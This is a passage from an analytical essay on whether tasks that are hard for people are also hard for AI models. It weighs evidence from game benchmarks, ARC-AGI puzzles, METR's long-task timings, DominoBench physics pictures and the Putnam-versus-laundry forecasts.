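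Three of the researchers also rated how much each game depends on each of seven abilities. The table groups the games by the ability they depend on most and gives the average score of all the models for each group.

| Main ability required | Games | Models' score (human median = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
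| Several abilities equally | 29 | 4.7 |
| Learning hidden rules | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |

These results are nearly the reverse of what the perception reading predicts. The models did best at games that mostly require recognising and matching objects, and much worse at games that require planning. The last three rows contain only eight games, so their order means little. But when Ying and colleagues counted every game that required an ability, not only those that required it most, the models were again weakest at planning, memory and learning hidden rules. A defender of the perception reading could reply that pausing the games removed most of the physical skill, and that cartoon graphics are easier to interpret than a real kitchen.

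One of the games was a copy of Angry Birds. GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, as if gravity didn't exist, and sometimes fired away from the targets. The keyboard controls may explain part of this, since models in *DeepPHY* stated an angle instead and had less trouble aiming than predicting what would collapse.

The participants also rated how challenging they found each game, with an average of 59 out of 100. Comparing those ratings with the models' scores would be the most direct test of the inverse reading so far, but Ying and colleagues don't report the comparison. They do mention that the models beat the median person in a handful of easy games in which a simple strategy was enough. If the inverse reading were right, the models should have done best at the hard games.

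### Learning an unfamiliar game

People may do well at these games because designers make games for people, as Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue in a paper covered by Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Players have handled objects since infancy, so they start any new game with the sort of prior knowledge that helps beginners at Atari. A program that learns by exploring may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. Togelius and his colleagues propose a harder test than AI GameStore's. A program would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store after only as much practice as a person needs.

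This explains why games that are easy for people can be hard for machines, but not why games that are hard for people should be easy for machines, so it supports only half of the inverse reading.

Togelius and his colleagues also wrote that a language model facing a game it hasn't seen before will almost certainly fail. That was a fair description of older models, but it is too strong for those of mid-2026. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, found that GPT-4o-mini failed most of 540 levels from 118 small games, including levels that are straightforward for people, though GPT-4o-mini was a small model even for its time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed and completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. However,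 OpenAI chose which successes to report, and Slay the Spire 2 isn't entirely unfamiliar because it is a sequel.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games in which prior knowledge is meant to help as little as possible. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and anything that resembled an existing game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or even the aim.

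The foundation paid ten members of the public to try each game, and kept the game only if at least two of them solved every level. So when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that *some* people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the scale used for the models.

That scale rewards efficiency. If the median successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

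(*h* ÷ *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 hidden games used to test companies' models. It would have got about that score by solving only the first level of four games as efficiently as a person. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

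Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. OpenAI had complained that ARC Prize's standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn, with only its brief notes to help. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps Astra's reasoning and summarises old material.

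In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a very large improvement in two months. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses.

The Provider Adapter arguably makes for a fairer comparison between models and people, because a person remembers what they were thinking a move ago. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with that harness too. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

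No higher score seems to have followed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives the same two figures, and it was written after OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It also reports that independent researchers doubt whether the scores demonstrate general intelligence. ARC Prize doesn't claim that they do, since the games have fixed goals and always respond to the same move in the same way.

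The low March scores are poor evidence for the inverse reading, because the benchmark was designed to produce that pattern. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The later rise in scores is more informative. By September the best score had risen more than a hundredfold, although the games were no harder for people than in March. A forecaster who knew only how easy people found the games could not have predicted that rise. The AI GameStore results may also be out of date, because they come from models older than any of these.

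### Harder versions of the same task

Human difficulty is a much better guide when the tasks are alike. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier benchmarks, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds for one from the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the scores of seven systems on both sets in May 2025.

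| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (a 2024 contest entry) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's o1-pro | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Icecuber (a 2020 contest entry) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

All seven systems did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people longer. The drop is clear, although the ARC-AGI-2 scores are too low to rank the systems because the foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. But the drop is weaker evidence that human difficulty predicts AI difficulty, because the designers made ARC-AGI-2 to be harder for AI. The ARC-AGI-3 games have the same weakness. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which the foundation describes as harder for both people and AI, but the foundation itself had sorted the games that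 way.

Software tasks provide broader evidence. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took them from a few seconds to many hours. Models failed more often at tasks that took people longer, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. The models of early 2025 nearly always completed tasks that took people under four minutes, but completed fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

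That is strong evidence against the inverse reading, at least for software. But time isn't the same as felt difficulty, because a long task can be easy but tedious. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to make a mistake, so its success rate can fall steeply with length even if no minute of the work is harder than any other. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal error in each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a one-hour task is 0.99^60, or 55%, and its chance of completing an eight-hour task is 0.99^480, or 0.8%. The very wide range of task lengths also makes a high correlation easier to get. Among tasks that all take people about an hour, human time would predict a model's success much less well.

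These results agree with the positive correlations that other researchers found for families of puzzles and for computer tasks. Human difficulty is still an imperfect predictor, even among similar games. Agent57 mastered Skiing last among the Atari games, although the human tester found it easy.

### Mathematics and laundry

In the 2016 survey, the median researcher expected robots to need 5.5 years, until around the start of 2022, to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker. The median forecast for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a famously hard mathematics contest for university students in North America, was 35 years. Most people would also consider the Putnam harder than folding laundry.

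AI has very probably reached the Putnam milestone already. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics. This is the company's own claim, and solving one research problem is different from scoring well on twelve problems in a day. But a program that could solve the conjecture could probably also match very good students on the Putnam.

The laundry milestone requires a robot to fold clothes with a shop worker's speed and neatness, so a video of a robot folding a shirt isn't enough to show that it has been met. It is unclear whether any robot met that standard by late 2026.

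The ranking was a poor forecast whether or not robots can fold laundry that well. If they still can't, the researchers had the order wrong. If a laboratory could have done it on schedule in 2022, the order was right, but the mathematics followed within about five years instead of the predicted thirty.

This pair fits the perception reading well, because laundry requires sight and touch while mathematics is highly abstract. It also fits an explanation that doesn't involve human abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers it well and a program can check the answers exactly. Much of mathematics meets both conditions, since textbooks are plentiful and software can check a formal proof, but laundry meets neither. A laboratory has to build a robot and collect its own data on how cloth behaves. This explanation resembles the structural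 view of games, except that written knowledge partly replaces self-play.

One pair can't decide between these explanations, particularly one that people quote *because* the result was so surprising.

### Predicting a chain reaction

A task closer to Angry Birds helps separate seeing from reasoning. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on still pictures of contraptions made of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. Someone pushes a ball, and the model has to predict which people in the picture will be hit. The 854 pictures come in almost identical pairs. In one pair, a seesaw's counterweight is 1.25 squares wide in the first picture and 1.5 in the second, which determines whether spikes come down on a person lying underneath.

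A model that gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair is right half the time about the person whose fate changes. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, was right about that person 75% of the time, which tied for the best result on the full set. Four Claude models were right 57–61% of the time. Astra got everyone's fate right in both pictures for only 39% of the pairs.

Poor vision explains little of this. On a smaller set of 124 pictures, Ferrara gave three Claude models the exact coordinates of every object as text, and their accuracy rose by at most six percentage points. Supplying the calculation that determined the outcome, along with the numbers it needed, helped far more. On the full set, it raised the four Claude models' accuracy to 82–86%, but Astra's only to 80%. For the Claude models, the hard part was working out which quantity mattered and estimating it. This counts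 against the perception reading if perception means only vision, but not if it includes a feel for how objects move.

DominoBench can't show whether the inverse reading is right, because Ferrara didn't measure how well people do. He cites earlier studies in which people were better than vision models at predicting what happens in videos of similar scenes, but his own pictures may be hard for people too. He deliberately chose scenes in which a small difference changes the outcome, so people can't rely on rough predictions, as they probably can in Angry Birds.

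### Within one kind of task and across kinds

These results broadly agree with one reply to the forum post on Moravec's paradox, which said that how hard tasks feel to people ranks similar tasks fairly well but different kinds of task badly. Harder grid puzzles and longer software tasks are also harder for models, but AI managed the Putnam before laundry, or at least the gap between them was nothing like what human difficulty would predict.

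The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. Designers made some of the harder puzzles to be hard for both people and machines, and the mismatches between different kinds of task became famous because they were mismatches. A fair test would draw pairs of tasks at random, some of the same kind and some of different kinds, and count how often people and a model agree on which is harder. The AI GameStore data would allow a small version of this test, since it includes people's ratings, the models' scores and the abilities each game requires.

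"Kind" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise, whenever the harder of two tasks for people was the easier one for machines, a defender could say the tasks were of different kinds, and nothing could refute the rule. Skiing and Pong look like the same kind of task to someone who doesn't know that the rewards in Skiing come late. The abilities that Ying and colleagues rated are one possible basis, because the ratings came from written descriptions of each ability and didn't use the models' scores.

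If the rule holds, a forecaster can use human difficulty to extend a trend within a field, but not to compare fields. METR's results might help predict when models will complete software tasks that take people a week. They are almost no help in predicting when a robot will be able to fold laundry, even though folding a shirt takes a person less than a minute.

General AI has to handle every kind of task, so its arrival date depends on the kind that machines master last. How hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to which kind that will be. Suppose general AI requires ten kinds of ability, and each has a 90% chance of being ready by some date. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.9^10, or 35%. If they all depend on the same underlying progress, the chance could be as high as 90%.

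General-purpose models make the higher figure more plausible than it was when each game needed its own program. Across the seven models in AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between success at the games and a general index of AI ability, so models that were better at other things were usually also better at unfamiliar games. But seven models is a very small sample, and all of them scored far below people at the games. Models can also improve in every field and still reach human level in some fields many years before others.
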